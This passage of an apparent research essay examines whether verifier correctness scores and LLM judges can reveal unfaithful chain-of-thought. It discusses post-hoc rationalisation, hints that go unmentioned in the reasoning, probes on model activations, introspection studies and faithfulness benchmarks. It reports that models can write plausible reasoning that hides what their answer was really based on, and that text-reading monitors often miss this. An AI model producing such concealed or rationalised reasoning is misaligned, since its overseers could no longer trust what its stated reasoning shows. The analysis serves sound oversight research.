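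A preference for familiar text could explain some of the remainder. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own programs among the texts with the lowest perplexity. A separate verifier avoids direct self-preference, but it may assign equally low perplexity to text in the generator's style if the two models had similar training.

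### Long and confident writing

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested the effect of style by giving five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, then padding one summary with redundant text or rewriting it in a more assertive tone. Either change shifted 4% to 11% of the verdicts toward the altered summary.

Having the judge first assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made the problem worse, with shifts of 8% to 14%. This may be because padding can pass for completeness and an assertive tone for fluency. Having the judge first write notes with exact quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, reduced the shifts to between 0% and 2%.

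The study gives no confidence intervals, and style has less room to affect a judgment of whether a single step is correct than a judgment of which summary is better. Still, the result fits Xie and colleagues' observation that hedged wording tended to lower a step's score. A developer could have another model rewrite every chain in the same plain style before scoring it, but that model might correct an error or add one, and the score would then no longer apply to the original reasoning. Scoring a sample of chains before and after padding is safer, and at least shows how large the effect is.

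### Scoring without token probabilities

Everything so far assumes access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but *GYROval* reported in September 2026 that commercial interfaces rarely expose the probabilities of the options. Access depends on the model as well as the company. For example, Roytburg and colleagues obtained token probabilities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface. If an interface lists only the few most likely tokens, the letter of the less likely option may be missing, and the developer then knows only that its probability is below that of the last token listed.

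The closest substitute is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "correct". With n independent samples and an observed share p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If 80% of 20 samples answer "correct", the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09, so the true probability could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take 400 samples. With three samples, the number Xie and colleagues used for GPT-4, the error is 0.23.

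Sampling is especially poor at separating high scores. A step with a true score of 0.99 gets "correct" in all 20 samples about 82% of the time, and one with 0.999 does so about 98% of the time. Token probabilities would rank the second step higher, but the sampled counts will usually tie.

The count of "correct" answers estimates the token probability only if the model samples at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a verifier that gives "correct" a probability of 0.60 would choose it 69% of the time, and at 0 would always choose it. Developers can't always set the temperature, and Meyer and colleagues found that the interface for Claude Sonnet 5 didn't allow it. If the model reasons before it answers, the count instead measures how often its written checks end in approval.

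More samples reduce only the random error. If a prompt favours option A, 400 samples will measure the biased score precisely, so it is better to divide the samples among swapped options and different wordings. Twenty verdicts on the same step are also not 20 independent opinions, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts on one item as correlated. Meyer and colleagues saw a similar problem when they sampled new answers instead of verdicts. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

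The model can instead state its confidence as a number, which takes only one call. This number may not match the token probability, and the evidence on its quality is mixed. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, with calibration errors below 0.05. These figures are very uncertain because each model made fewer than ten mistakes on the 99 trivia questions.

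Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for calibration. In all six chat models, stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True), with calibration errors of 0.41 to 0.71. The difference is probably due largely to the share of answers that were right in each test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each exam question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, whereas more than 90% were right in the trivia study. A model that states high confidence in nearly everything will look well calibrated on the trivia questions and badly calibrated on the exam options.

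## Whether a correctness score can show what an answer was based on

Better prompts and averaging can remove much of the measurement error in a correctness score. But even an error-free score might be unable to show that an answer came from the stated reasoning. The argument for this is short:

1. A given verifier's score depends only on the question and the text of the chain.
2. Different processes can produce the same text, such as honest working and a hinted answer justified afterwards.
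3. The verifier therefore gives both the same score, so the score can't tell them apart.

### What the verifier receives

In the formula that Xie and colleagues use, the probability of (A) depends on the evaluation prompt, the question and the steps so far, not on the generator's internal activations or on what the generator would have answered under other conditions. A different verifier or a reworded prompt would change the score without adding information about the generator. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) similarly argues that language-model judges and trained step scorers can hardly establish whether a particular chain reflects the model's internal decision, because they rely mainly on the visible text.

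In terms of probability,

P(faithful | question, chain, score) = P(faithful | question, chain).

The score adds no information for someone who has already drawn every possible inference from the question and the chain. It can still help someone who hasn't read the chain or can't follow it, but only as a summary of what the text contains.

### One text, two processes

Suppose that two generators write the same three lines of arithmetic in the earlier example of 17 × 24 and the colleague's notes. One does the multiplication, and the other takes 408 from the notes. A separate verifier receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same score.

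The example has to be slightly different if there is only one generator. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the activations at each token depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point, so the same full prompt and text give the same internal computation (apart from tiny numerical differences). But one generator could write the three lines once with the notes in its prompt and once without them. If the developer passes only the multiplication problem and the chain to the verifier, the scores will again be equal. This can also happen when a company hides part of a model's reasoning, because two runs can differ in the hidden part and end with the same visible text.

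Giving the verifier the notes helps only a little, because they show that the generator could have copied the answer but not whether it did.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes some direct evidence that models behave like the second generator. Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, although the text did not reveal this.

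The text of a single step can also be a poor guide to its effect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the chance that a model would reach its eventual answer. They cut the chain off at each step, had the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice flagged a possible mistake and went back to check. The first check, of the problem set-up, made no difference. The second, of the coordinates of a point, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The two steps read much alike and both are reasonable, so a correctness score would probably not separate them.

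This measure doesn't quite capture faithfulness. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect, because the model would almost always have written something equivalent. But the example shows that similar text can play very different roles in producing an answer.

### A valid chain that is unfaithful, and the reverse

The argument so far concerns identical texts. A score could fail that test and still be right about most chains, so it is worth checking what it does when validity and faithfulness come apart. In this table the scores are invented, but a good verifier should produce something like them:

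| Chain | Where the answer came from | Valid? | Faithful? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | The generator copied 408 from the notes | yes | no | 0.99 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, total 418 | The generator made a slip and carried it through | no | yes | 0.05 |

Both scores are right about validity but wrong as measures of faithfulness, and they rank the unfaithful chain above the faithful one. A better verifier would make this worse. One that missed the error in 17 × 4 would give the two chains similar scores, while one that always caught it would always rank the unfaithful chain higher. The collection that Shen and colleagues labelled contains many examples of both kinds of chain.

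A low score is ambiguous as well. Suppose the colleague's notes wrongly give 418, and the generator works backwards from that number. It has to include an error to reach 418, and "17 × 4 = 78" is a natural one. The text is then the same as in the second row, but the chain is unfaithful. The verifier correctly detects an error in both cases, but its score doesn't show whether the error led to the wrong answer or was added to justify it.

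If the slip was a genuine multiplication error, the developer has learned that the generator is unreliable at multiplication. If the generator worked backwards from an answer in its prompt, its multiplication may be fine, and the problem is that it adopts whatever answer appears there.

### Visible gaps as statistical evidence

One objection is that this standard is too strict. Doctors use symptoms that don't occur in every patient, and a correctness score could similarly be useful if unfaithful chains tend to score lower. They might, because a generator that already has its answer may skip steps or reach a conclusion its reasoning doesn't support, and a verifier can detect both.

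The objection is sound as far as it goes. The argument rules out telling identical texts apart, but it doesn't rule out a correlation across many different texts. How much the correlation is worth depends on how often faithful and unfaithful chains get high scores. Suppose that 70% of a generator's chains are faithful, and consider three invented sets of questions:

| Questions | Faithful chains with a high score | Unfaithful chains with a high score | Share faithful, given a high score |
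|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful chains often have gaps | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Easy questions, few gaps anywhere | 95% | 93% | 70% |
| Hard questions with correct hints | 40% | 90% | 51% |

In the first row, a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness, raising its probability from 70% to 79%. In the second, a high score provides almost no evidence, and in the third it is evidence against faithfulness. The third case can arise because honest attempts at hard questions often contain mistakes, while a generator that starts from the right answer can choose steps that lead to it. A developer who measured the correlation on the first set and applied it to the third would mistake evidence against faithfulness for evidence of it.

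Using the score as evidence therefore requires labelled chains from the same generator, on the same kind of question, with similar cues in the prompt that could sway the answer. The labels also have to be based on something other than the appearance of the text. If people label a chain unfaithful because it skips a step, and the verifier lowers its score for the same reason, the two will agree even if skipped steps have nothing to do with how the generator reached its answer. Shen and colleagues use labels with this weakness and leave checking the visible signs against the model's internals to future work.

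Du and colleagues' results suggest that it is hardest to tell from the text which steps mattered when the answer is right, which is where that information would be most needed. They trained models to predict from the text which steps had a large effect on the final answer. On a measure where chance is about 0.02 and the practical maximum is roughly 0.5 to 0.6, the models reached 0.28 to 0.30 for chains with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 for chains with right ones. Part of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy cue, because the decisive step there is often the one that states the answer. High correctness scores go mostly to chains with right answers, so they tend to go to chains whose text was a poor guide to which steps mattered.

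The correlation between the score and faithfulness can also weaken once a developer acts on the score. Keeping only high-scoring chains removes unfaithful chains with obvious gaps but leaves the polished unfaithful ones. Training the generator to earn high scores may only teach it to leave fewer gaps. Neither step rewards the generator for basing its answers on the reasoning it writes.

### Whether a model knows the basis of its own answers

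Another objection applies only to self-evaluation, where each model scores its own text. Two models that wrote the same text could then give it different scores. Perhaps a model that tends to copy answers from notes can detect that it would have copied this one.

The model that scores the chain has the same weights as the model that wrote it, but no record of how the chain was produced. Xie and colleagues give the model a new prompt with new worked examples, and it processes the chain from the beginning, computing new activations in a different context. As Kadavath and colleagues observed, the model can't distinguish tokens it generated from tokens it didn't.

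The question is also about whether the answer is correct, not what the answer was based on. Kadavath and colleagues note that P(True) concerns the world, even if the model itself proposed the answer. A model can judge whether 17 × 24 is 408 without considering why it wrote 408 earlier.

They contrast P(True) with P(IK), where "IK" stands for "I know". This is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, and the model predicts it from the question before any answer exists. They trained models to make this prediction and then tested whether it reflected self-knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. For the test, they used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture, but different training text. In a set of trivia questions, 650 were ones that only model A answered correctly, and 826 were ones that only model B did:

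| Questions answered correctly only by | Mean prediction from A | Mean prediction from B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Model B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone could answer. Difficulty can't explain this, because an easier question would raise both models' predictions. But the differences are only about 0.06, and a second test gave mixed results. Predictors of B's knowledge worked better when their training started from B rather than A (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference for predictors of A's knowledge.

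This is evidence that a model can have some information about itself that another model lacks, but that information is about which questions the model can answer, not how it reached a particular answer. In another result from the same paper, a model gave a P(IK) of 18% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, and 78% once the prompt included an article containing the answer. The increase was sensible, but the score of 78% doesn't show whether the model would answer from memory or from the article. A faithfulness score would have to capture that kind of difference.

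### Evidence on introspection

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its own internal states by a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker standard to showing a person a thermometer reading taken while that person slept. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

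To test this, they had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. The test is somewhat unfair because temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them, so the network may have no internal trace of it to report. The definition is still useful for judging self-evaluation. If another model of similar size can score the chain equally well from the text, the generator's score involves no special access.

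*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have some access to their internal states. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

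A second experiment bears more directly on what an answer was based on. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey first injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with its earlier activations, not just with the text.

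This suggests how self-evaluation could get around the argument. The model still has access to its activations from writing a chain if the developer asks about the chain in the same conversation, directly after the model has written it, but not if the developer copies the chain into a new prompt, as Xie and colleagues do. The developer would also have to ask what the answer was based on instead of whether it is correct, and adjust for the higher scores that models give to text in their own turn. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and found that a model tricked into accepting the word would also invent a reason for having said it. These were the strongest models in the study, and newer ones may do better.

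Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even after instructions that explained the difference. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, rather than that someone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better, so success on those tests didn't require access to the model's internals. The researchers couldn't run their new condition on the Claude models, so those larger models may still have an ability that the open ones lack.

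The closest result to what a faithfulness score needs comes from Plunkett and others (2025), as described by Singh and colleagues. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The models were therefore correctly reporting what their decisions were based on, with good controls against guessing from the input. But the weights were a stable habit instilled by training, which the model may have stored as a fact about itself, whereas taking one answer from one colleague's notes is a single event. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed overall, which seems right.

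### What hidden states contain that the verdict doesn't

A model might hold information about its reasoning that doesn't appear in its answers to questions. Researchers look for this information by training probes on the model's activations.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with a set-up very close to a correctness score. Two models wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No", in one token, to whether each program was correct. The verdicts were mediocre. The researchers then tried to predict which verdicts were right, using either the probability of the verdict or a probe. They trained the probe on one set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and tested it on held-out problems from the same set and on a different set (BigCodeBench). The AUROCs were:

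| Model | Test set | Probability of the verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | same | 0.569 | 0.829 |
| gpt-oss-20b | different | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | same | 0.672 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | different | 0.552 | 0.480 |

On familiar problems, the gpt-oss activations contained far more information about the verdict's reliability than the verdict's probability did. On unfamiliar problems, both probes scored slightly below chance. They may have learned which kinds of problem the model misjudges in one benchmark rather than a general sign of a mistaken verdict.

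Other results are also mixed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a detector that already used the model's outputs raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. Armstrong and colleagues found that a measure fitted to the activations for science questions carried over to exam questions in related subjects, but not to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one behind its stated confidence. A model's statements may therefore leave much of the information in its activations unused.

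There is a reason to expect better results for the basis of an answer than for its correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. A decision that the model makes itself, such as whether to refuse, must be encoded somewhere in the computation that produces it. The same should hold for whether an answer came from arithmetic or from a colleague's notes. The activations must differ between the two cases, although a simple probe may not be able to find the difference.

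Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found in *Catching rationalization in the act* that probes can detect at least part of this difference. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint and looked at cases where the answer matched the hint but the chain never mentioned it. In some of these cases the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint, and in others it would have given the same one. A probe applied at the end of the chain separated the two groups better than GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

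The comparison favours the probes a little, since they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano is a small model. A stronger reader might find more in the text. Still, if a probe does as well before the chain is generated as a reader does with the full chain, that is good evidence that the activations contain information about the basis of an answer that is hard to get from the text. A correctness score doesn't use that information, because it comes from a separate reading of the chain and estimates whether the reasoning is correct rather than what the answer was based on.

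### When a program computes the answer

In program-aided reasoning, the chain seems guaranteed to be faithful, because the answer is whatever the program returns. Xie and colleagues define the answer distribution so that an answer has a probability above zero only if running the chain produces it. But in ordinary text, the generator can write reasoning that leads to one answer and then give a different one.

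The interpreter guarantees that the answer comes from the program, which is a good reply to the worry that the answer ignored the reasoning. This guarantee doesn't depend on the score. A program that scores 0.05 produces its answer just as surely as one that scores 0.95 or one that was never scored.

It also covers only the path from the program to the answer. It doesn't explain why the generator wrote that program. The crudest case is a program that consists of `answer = 408`, which runs perfectly and explains nothing. A verifier or a human reader would notice that. Other cases are much harder to spot. Suppose a problem says that a shop takes 10% off a $100 coat and then "another 10%". The generator could write either of these:

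```
price = 100 * 0.9 * 0.9      # 81
price = 100 * (1 - 0.2)      # 80
```

The first line takes the second discount off the reduced price, while the second line takes both discounts off the original price. If a note in the prompt gives the answer as 80, the generator may pick the second reading for that reason alone. The program does produce 80, and a verifier that accepts the reading will give the line a high score. The note influences only which line is chosen, so running the chosen line can't reveal that influence.

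The guarantee doesn't cover comments or unused variables either. The interpreter will skip even a long comment that justifies the second reading. A developer can mechanically trace which lines affect the result, which is a better check on those lines than any score. But the approach only works for problems that a program can express, which excludes questions such as whether a contract is fair. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise says that translating reasoning into symbolic form avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended ones.

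### Asking about faithfulness directly

A developer could ask the verifier about faithfulness instead of correctness. The prompt might ask whether the chain (A) reflects how the model reached its answer or (B) justifies an answer it already had. The probability of (A) would then be a faithfulness score, at least in what it is meant to measure.

The change helps. A verifier with this prompt need not penalise an honest mistake, so it could accept the chain that ends in 418. It can also look for signs unrelated to validity, such as a conclusion that appears before the reasoning for it, or a hint in the prompt that the chain never mentions. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looked for errors in individual steps with one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain. The second agreed better with the human labels in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The annotators based those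 labels on visible signs, so the comparison shows that the second judge was better at finding the same signs, but not necessarily at identifying what the model did.

But whatever the prompt asks, the verifier still receives only the question and the text, so the two generators that wrote the same three lines about 17 × 24 would still get the same score. Du and colleagues tried a similar prompt, asking models directly how much each step had contributed to the final answer. Even the best model they prompted scored only about a ninth of the practical maximum on problems from the main test set. Larger models did better than small ones, so the text contains some usable information, but the models could not extract most of it even when the question was clearly worded.

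Changing the inputs is more likely to bring progress. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, treats faithfulness as a relation between the model's internal states and its visible text, and compares how the two develop over the chain. Someone without access to the internal states can still collect the generator's answers to the same question with and without the colleague's notes. If the answer changes from 408 to something else when the notes are removed, that change reveals more about the original chain than its score of 0.99 does.

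## How verdicts compare with labelled cases of unfaithful reasoning

Rerunning the generator with changed inputs takes extra computation and access to the generator. A verdict on the text needs neither, so it would still be useful if it agreed with faithfulness most of the time. Checking whether it does requires reasoning chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The main source of such labels is FaithCoT-Bench, built by Shen and colleagues.

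The 378 questions cover logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE-Bio). The generators, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered them with chains of thought. All four are weak by the standards of late 2026.

Two experts labelled each chain separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any chain they couldn't agree on. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful chains to post-hoc reasoning. Nearly all the rest were what the paper calls spurious reasoning chains, in which the steps look coherent but don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step (24%), followed by an argument for the chosen answer that neglects the other options (20%).

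### What knowing the right answers would achieve

The table shows how the labels relate to whether the answers are correct. The first column gives the counts from the paper, and the second gives those from the public dataset as of May 2026, which differ considerably. The lower half shows how well a detector would do if it knew which answers were wrong and called all of those chains unfaithful.

| | Paper | Public dataset |
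|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Correct answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| **Calling every wrong answer unfaithful** | | |
| Precision | 52% | 45% |
| Recall | 52% | 69% |
| F1 | 52 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 70% |

By the paper's counts, 578 of 1,183 reasoning chains (49%) are incorrect, unfaithful, or both. The paper's text gives this share as "nearly 40%", which appears to be a mistake.

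Shen and colleagues do not report the figures for the simple detector, which are calculated here from the counts. Precision is the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful, here 204 / (204 + 189). Recall is the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags, 204 / (204 + 185). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on a scale of 0 to 100.

An F1 of 52 is hardly better than the 49 that a detector would get by flagging every chain, based on the paper's counts. A detector that flagged nothing would be 67% accurate, because two-thirds of the chains are faithful. The simple detector has an AUROC of 0.64. A score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers, but contained no other information about faithfulness, would get the same AUROC on these chains, so 0.64 is a useful reference point for P(True).

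The calculation covers only answers. A verifier that judged every step perfectly could do better by catching gaps behind correct answers, which the experts often labelled unfaithful. It could also do worse, because it would flag honest mistakes in chains that the experts labelled faithful.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) ran a similar test on the public dataset, using wrong answers to predict unfaithfulness, and got an AUROC of 0.703. This is higher than 0.64 mainly because 69% of the unfaithful chains there have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the paper. They also found that the codes for correct and wrong answers were swapped in the dataset's documentation, which the maintainers corrected in July 2026.

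The difference between the two versions is a reason for caution. The number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107 even though the total grew by 120. These chains matter most for testing whether an unfaithful chain can still get a high correctness score, and their labels seem to be the least stable.

### Looking for errors and looking for unfaithfulness

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors on their chains. Two were simple baselines, including random guessing. Five changed the chain or the question to see whether the answer changed, and two used the generator's token probabilities. The last two were the language-model judges mentioned earlier, one for step errors and one for the faithfulness of the whole chain. Of the eleven, the step-error judge is most similar to a step-level correctness score.

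The judge of faithfulness, which did better in 14 of the 16 combinations of generator and subject, was often well ahead. For Llama 3.1 on the biomedical questions, for example, it had an F1 of 79.2, while the judge of step errors had 69.2. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA (52.6 against 53.4) and Llama 3.1 on algebra (67.8 against 70.3). Averaging the published figures over the four subjects gives:

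| Generator | F1, judge of step errors | F1, judge of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.9 | 47.4 |

Over all 16 combinations, the judge of step errors has an average F1 of 55 and the judge of faithfulness 62. These averages aren't strictly comparable with an F1 for the pooled chains, but looking for errors in the steps seems to have been only slightly better than knowing which answers were wrong.

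The gap between the judges was widest in logic, at 14 points on average, and narrowest in algebra, at under 3. In algebra, a skipped or unsupported step usually also counts as an error, so the two judges may have been scoring much the same thing.

Shen and colleagues conclude from the lower F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini that stronger models write unfaithful chains that are harder to detect. This may be partly true, but F1 also falls when unfaithful chains are rarer. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 62 if 45% of the chains are unfaithful, but only 33 if 20% are. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 100 is perfect, is less affected by how common unfaithful chains are. On the logic questions, the faithfulness judge had a lower F1 for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama 3.1 (71.2 against 77.7) but a higher kappa (58.8 against 45.6). For Gemini, kappa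 was lower than for Llama on both logic and algebra, so the base rate doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

The two detectors based on token probabilities did badly, with F1 below 58 in 15 of 16 tests and as low as 9.5. One of them, answer tracing, tracks the probability of the final answer after each step of the chain. In the baker problem, the generator's probability of answering 16 might be 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.95 after the second, and the detector treats such a rise as a sign of faithfulness. The other, information gain, compares how predictable the chain's words are with and without the question. Neither measures a model's probability of answering "correct", so their poor results aren't evidence against the correctness score, even though it is also a token probability.

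### Verdicts on correct and wrong answers

A detector can do well on the whole collection just by recognising wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested a judge, GPT-4o-mini, separately on chains with correct answers and chains with wrong answers. It rated each of the 1,303 chains from 0 (certainly faithful) to 100 (certainly unfaithful). They left the correct answer out of the prompt and told the model that faithful reasoning can reach a wrong answer.

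| Chains | AUROC, knowing which answers are wrong | AUROC, judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.703 | 0.782 |
| Correct answers only | 0.5 | 0.830 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.5 | 0.679 |

Within each group, the answers are either all correct or all wrong, so a score based only on answer correctness would have an AUROC of 0.5. The judge did much better on chains with correct answers, so it was clearly detecting something that the experts also saw. On chains with wrong answers, it had much more trouble telling honest mistakes from unfaithful ones, and its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.66 for each generator taken separately.

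The ratings also partly tracked correctness despite the instructions, predicting wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. A score designed to measure correctness would presumably track wrong answers more closely and be even less likely to separate honest mistakes from unfaithful ones.

Results varied a lot by subject. In algebra, the judge's AUROC was about 0.9 for both correct and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.724 for correct answers and 0.604 for wrong ones. Algebra is probably easier because each line has to follow from earlier ones, so gaps are easier to see. A chain about a common misconception can consist of loosely related facts whether or not the generator used them.

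This was a single judge with a single prompt, and the model was fairly weak by current standards. Its ratings were coarse, and seven values accounted for 98% of them. A token probability would distinguish more finely between chains, but the finer distinctions might have nothing to do with faithfulness.

### Labels based on the text

The main objection to all these results is that the experts relied on visible signs in the text, so a judge can agree with them by finding the same signs. Such agreement is likely because the experts' instructions and the faithfulness judge's prompt describe unfaithfulness in much the same terms, as post-hoc rationalisation or as gaps and contradictions in the reasoning. Both also offer the same three verdicts: faithful, unfaithful and uncertain.

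The experts' agreement with each other, a kappa of 81 to 97, shows that they applied the criteria consistently. It doesn't show that the criteria identify what the answer was based on, so it doesn't settle the objection. The experts had also discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve, which raises the kappa.

Some of the published examples show how uncertain the labels can be. One TruthfulQA question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The chain gives the word's origin as the Greek for "deep sleep" and concludes, correctly, that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion seems to follow from the etymology. A verifier would probably give this chain a high score, which would count as a mistake on the benchmark. In another case, about an ethnic group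 that loves dancing, the recorded reason for the label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is worded as a guess about the generator.

Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether the answer was right while labelling. This may also have influenced their labels, in which case some of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness would come from the labelling itself.

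If the labels mostly reflect the text, a detector that reads the generator's internals should have little advantage in predicting them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, by largely the same group as the benchmark, describes such a detector. It traces which internal features contributed to each sentence of a chain and compares the resulting structure with that of the written reasoning. The paper reports the best results on all four subjects for chains from Llama 3.1, but it leaves the benchmark's judge of faithfulness out of the comparison. With that judge included, the picture changes:

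| Subject | F1, detector using internals | F1, judge of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Algebra | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine | 79.7 | 79.2 |

A judge that only reads the text did far better than the detector on logic and about as well on two of the other subjects, though the comparison is rough because the detector needs labelled chains for training and the judge doesn't. This could mean that the text is a good guide to faithfulness, or that text-based labels favour methods that read text. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

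One result suggests that the labels reflect information that the judge can't detect. For Llama's chains with wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations as it read the finished chain. The probe had an AUROC of 0.656 and the judge 0.599, and their scores were almost uncorrelated. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.699. But this result is based on only 144 chains, and a stronger judge might have found the same information in the text.

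### A benchmark that uses "faithfulness" to mean validity

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, avoid uncertain labels by creating the flaws themselves. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. In one set of tests, they had a language model rewrite one step near the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. In another, they deleted some of the steps. They call the property tested in the first set causal faithfulness and the one in the second coverage faithfulness, but these amount to validity and completeness.

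The results are still useful because they show how well judges do the job a correctness score is meant for. In the first test, a judge read the earlier steps and one new step, then decided whether the new step followed from them. Xie and colleagues ask nearly the same question, but here the judge wrote a short explanation and then a verdict of 0 or 1, so the test produced no probability. In the second test, the judge read a whole chain and looked for the first step that didn't follow, if there was one.

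| Judge | Altered step flagged | Intact step flagged | Altered chain flagged | Intact chain flagged | Altered step correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges detected 83% to 95% of invalid single steps, but false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 5% of steps were invalid, only about 32% of the steps that o4-mini flagged would be invalid, and 14% of those that DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged. When assessing whole chains, the judges found fault with 40% to 55% of the solutions in which humans had approved every step.

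The test itself may cause some of the false alarms. The printed prompt for single steps contains the earlier steps but not the problem, so a step that uses a fact from the problem could look unsupported. Other false alarms may be real errors that the human annotators missed. The whole-chain test, however, may make errors easier to detect than usual, because the steps after the altered one are unchanged and often contradict it. In a real solution, later steps would usually build on the mistake.

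The judges did better on steps written in symbols than on steps written in words. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained considerably more mathematical notation than those it missed, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models are better at judging reasoning with a clear structure.

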